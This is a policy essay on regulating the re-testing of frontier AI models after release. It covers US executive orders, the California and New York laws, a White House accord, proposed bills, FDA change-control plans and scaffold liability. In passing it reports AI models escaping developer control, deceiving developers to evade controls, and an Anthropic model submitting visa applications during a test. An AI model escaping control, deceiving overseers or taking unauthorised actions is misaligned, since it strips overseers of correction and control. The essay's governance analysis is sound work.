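In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to create classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not set up tests for biological weapons or for models that act against their developers' wishes.

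The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. These partners would get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models.

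The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of its contents from news reports and people familiar with the process. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies were told to submit versions of their models as close to launch-ready as possible.

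The scheme is almost by definition a release test, because the order refers to models under development and the reported framework covers nearly finished ones. The order does not require a new test if someone later builds a scaffold that would push a released model over the NSA's threshold. The threshold is also secret, so outsiders cannot determine for themselves whether a model has crossed it.

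One reported detail does address an earlier stage, because the model stays in a high-security environment during the 30 days and the company limits its own employees' access. That could reduce the danger from staff use, but only at companies that volunteer and only for a month.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers some work, but they complained to Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Leaving these models out also fits the danger poorly, because a month of testing is most useful for a model that its developer cannot withdraw after release.

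In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, and others asked the president to publish the framework. They argued that the government should openly develop its process for reviewing frontier models (ARI, 2026). The good reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a test lasts and what happens after a bad result.

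The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who helps set the standard and then makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. This means no outside body with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the evidence, but government agencies would still make the decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

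This would make the release test more reliable but slower. The federation based its proposal on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP also requires approved companies to scan their systems for weaknesses every month and be assessed every year. If the government copied those requirements too, its AI testing would continue after release.

Another federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under separate voluntary agreements. NIST, its parent agency, says the center has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. The center has the expertise to re-test old models but cannot compel companies to provide them.

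The government can act after a model's release even without an AI law. In June 2026, a government directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, though Executive Order 14409 gave the government no power to issue such a directive. This kind of intervention can be fast, but companies cannot plan for it because there is no published rule on which test results would lead to it.

### California and New York

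California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

These large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This second summary is SB 53's most useful contribution to repeated evaluation, because it is due even when no model is released. But the state receives only the company's conclusions and has no right to test the models.

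Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model escaping its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

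California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with up to 3%, or $300 million, under the EU's AI Act. The fine is so small that SB 53 probably works mainly through publicity. If a company publishes a promise to re-test a model and doesn't keep it, the company looks bad as well as violating California law.

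New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 after amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. Developers must report incidents sooner than under SB 53, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so some of the office's staff may be used to examining the same company year after year.

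### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports.

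The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. Critics told the Associated Press that the wording was vague and that the government was trusting self-policing too much.

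The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

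The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and still have no report by the following summer. But the accord could help with re-testing, because an auditor who checks a company's controls has reason to examine products already on sale. How much it helps will depend on contracts that the companies write and pay for.

Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the White House's new task force has also told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a number of days.

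A Defense Department official is building a system for these reports, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it could include many incidents outside California's definition. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should deal with the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

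### Bills and proposals

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan's newsletter that such oversight should be open to questions and not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

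The requirement to show imminent danger would be especially hard to meet after a re-test. An evaluator might find that a year-old model could now help a novice make a biological weapon, without knowing of anyone trying to make one. That finding would be a strong reason to restrict the model, but a judge might not call the catastrophe imminent. A bill could avoid this problem by letting the government act when a model crosses a capability threshold set in advance.

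Britain has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world but no law requiring companies to work with it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on international principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He has indicated that the principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in September 2024, including one that would have required developers to test AI systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

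### How the US handles changes to medical AI

American regulators already oversee AI products that change after approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before doctors may use them, including software that looks for disease in scans. Normally, a manufacturer must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Returning for each such change is slow for software that its maker could improve every few months.

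In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for AI into three parts:

1. A description of each change the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the methods and the results a new version must achieve.
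3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a sealed set of test images and raise false alarms for no more than 8% of healthy patients. A version that finds 94% and has a false alarm rate of 7% can go to hospitals immediately. If the next version finds only 90%, the company cannot release it under the plan.

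If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia as well, it needs a new application, because that changes the device's purpose. It also has to go back to the FDA to lower the 92% requirement. The company sets its triggers and pass marks before it has a poor result it might want to excuse, and a regulator approves them.

Other duties apply once the device is in use. A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must also report, so the FDA does not depend entirely on the manufacturer.

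For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a study after approval. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and can then require a recall. These powers cover all four questions in the table at the start of this section.

The system works less well than intended. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined incident reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting database was insufficient for assessing whether such devices were safe and effective. A doctor may notice that a patient was harmed but not realise, and so not report, that the software had become less accurate.

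### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A medical device has an intended use, so the regulator knows what to measure. A general-purpose model can write a poem, diagnose a rash or attack a network, and no plan could list a pass mark for everything it can do. A plan could still cover a few dangerous abilities, as companies' safety policies already do.

The plan for a frontier model would also need a maximum score, because the model is dangerous when it gets better at certain things. The lung software needs only a minimum, since any improvement is welcome. Weak testing makes a medical device look worse than it is and delays its maker, but it makes a frontier model look safer and speeds up its release, so a regulator would have to check how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

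A third difference is that people rarely use lung software to hurt someone on purpose. Medical reports can reveal a pattern of accidents because patients and doctors want to find the cause, but a criminal who gets help from a model hides it.

Most importantly, a change control plan covers only changes made by the manufacturer, so it would not cover a scaffold that someone else publishes. It would suit a developer that already intends to add a browser and later a longer memory, and it could save both the company and the AI Office a good deal of work.

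### The burden on small developers

A re-test costs roughly the same whoever built the model. In the earlier example, computing and human comparison runs together cost $624,000. That is about 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and about 12% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. The start-up might have to pay this again for every model it keeps on sale.

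California's revenue threshold protects small companies, but a small company with rich investors could train a very capable model and publish the weights. The EU instead uses training computation, which is more closely related to how dangerous a model is. However, a fixed computation threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation.

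Regulators could reduce the burden of re-testing without exempting dangerous models. A small developer could begin with cheap automated tests and pay for a full re-test only if its model's scores were close to those of a model known to be dangerous. A public body, funded jointly by the industry, could run the expensive biology and hacking tests for companies that cannot afford them, which would also save each company from building its own tests.

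Secret rules also burden small companies. A large developer can send someone to a White House meeting, but a start-up that was not invited cannot prepare for a test whose threshold and format it has never seen. The government could publish the procedure with very little effort or expense.

### When someone else builds the scaffold

A law has to specify who is responsible when an outside company makes a model more capable. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did.

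Few enhancements use enough computation to shift the duties to the company that makes them. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ to take over the duties. Fine-tuning with 0.1% of the original computation, as with Toolformer, would take 3 × 10²², about 1/330 of that threshold. A scaffold takes no training, so the company that builds it does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, though it may have duties under other parts of the Act if, for example, it sells a system for screening job applicants.

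The duty therefore stays with the original developer. There is a good case for this, because the developer has the dangerous-capability tests and a version of the model without refusals, and it can restrict access to a model on its own servers. It also earns money from every customer's scaffold. Under the Code, developers should watch leaderboards and software repositories, so a developer could hardly claim to have missed a scaffold that topped a public benchmark.

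But the developer cannot test a scaffold it never sees, such as one its builder keeps private or runs with an open-weight model.

One alternative is to follow the FDA, which gives a manufacturer's duties to anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. A similar rule for AI would put responsibility on whoever created the new danger. That would work for a large company selling a hacking agent, but it would be unreasonable for a volunteer who publishes a free coding scaffold and has no way to find out whether it also helps with biological weapons.

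A lighter duty would make more sense for most scaffold builders. They could tell the model's developer when their scaffold produces a large gain on a public benchmark, and let the developer's evaluators use it in a re-test, which the developer would have to run by a fixed date. Companies that sell agents for hacking or laboratory work would have to test the whole system themselves, because they know what it is for.

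Open-weight models would need a further rule, since the original developer may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to act on new test results. A public testing body is the best candidate to re-test the strongest of these models with new scaffolds and warn the people who must defend against them.
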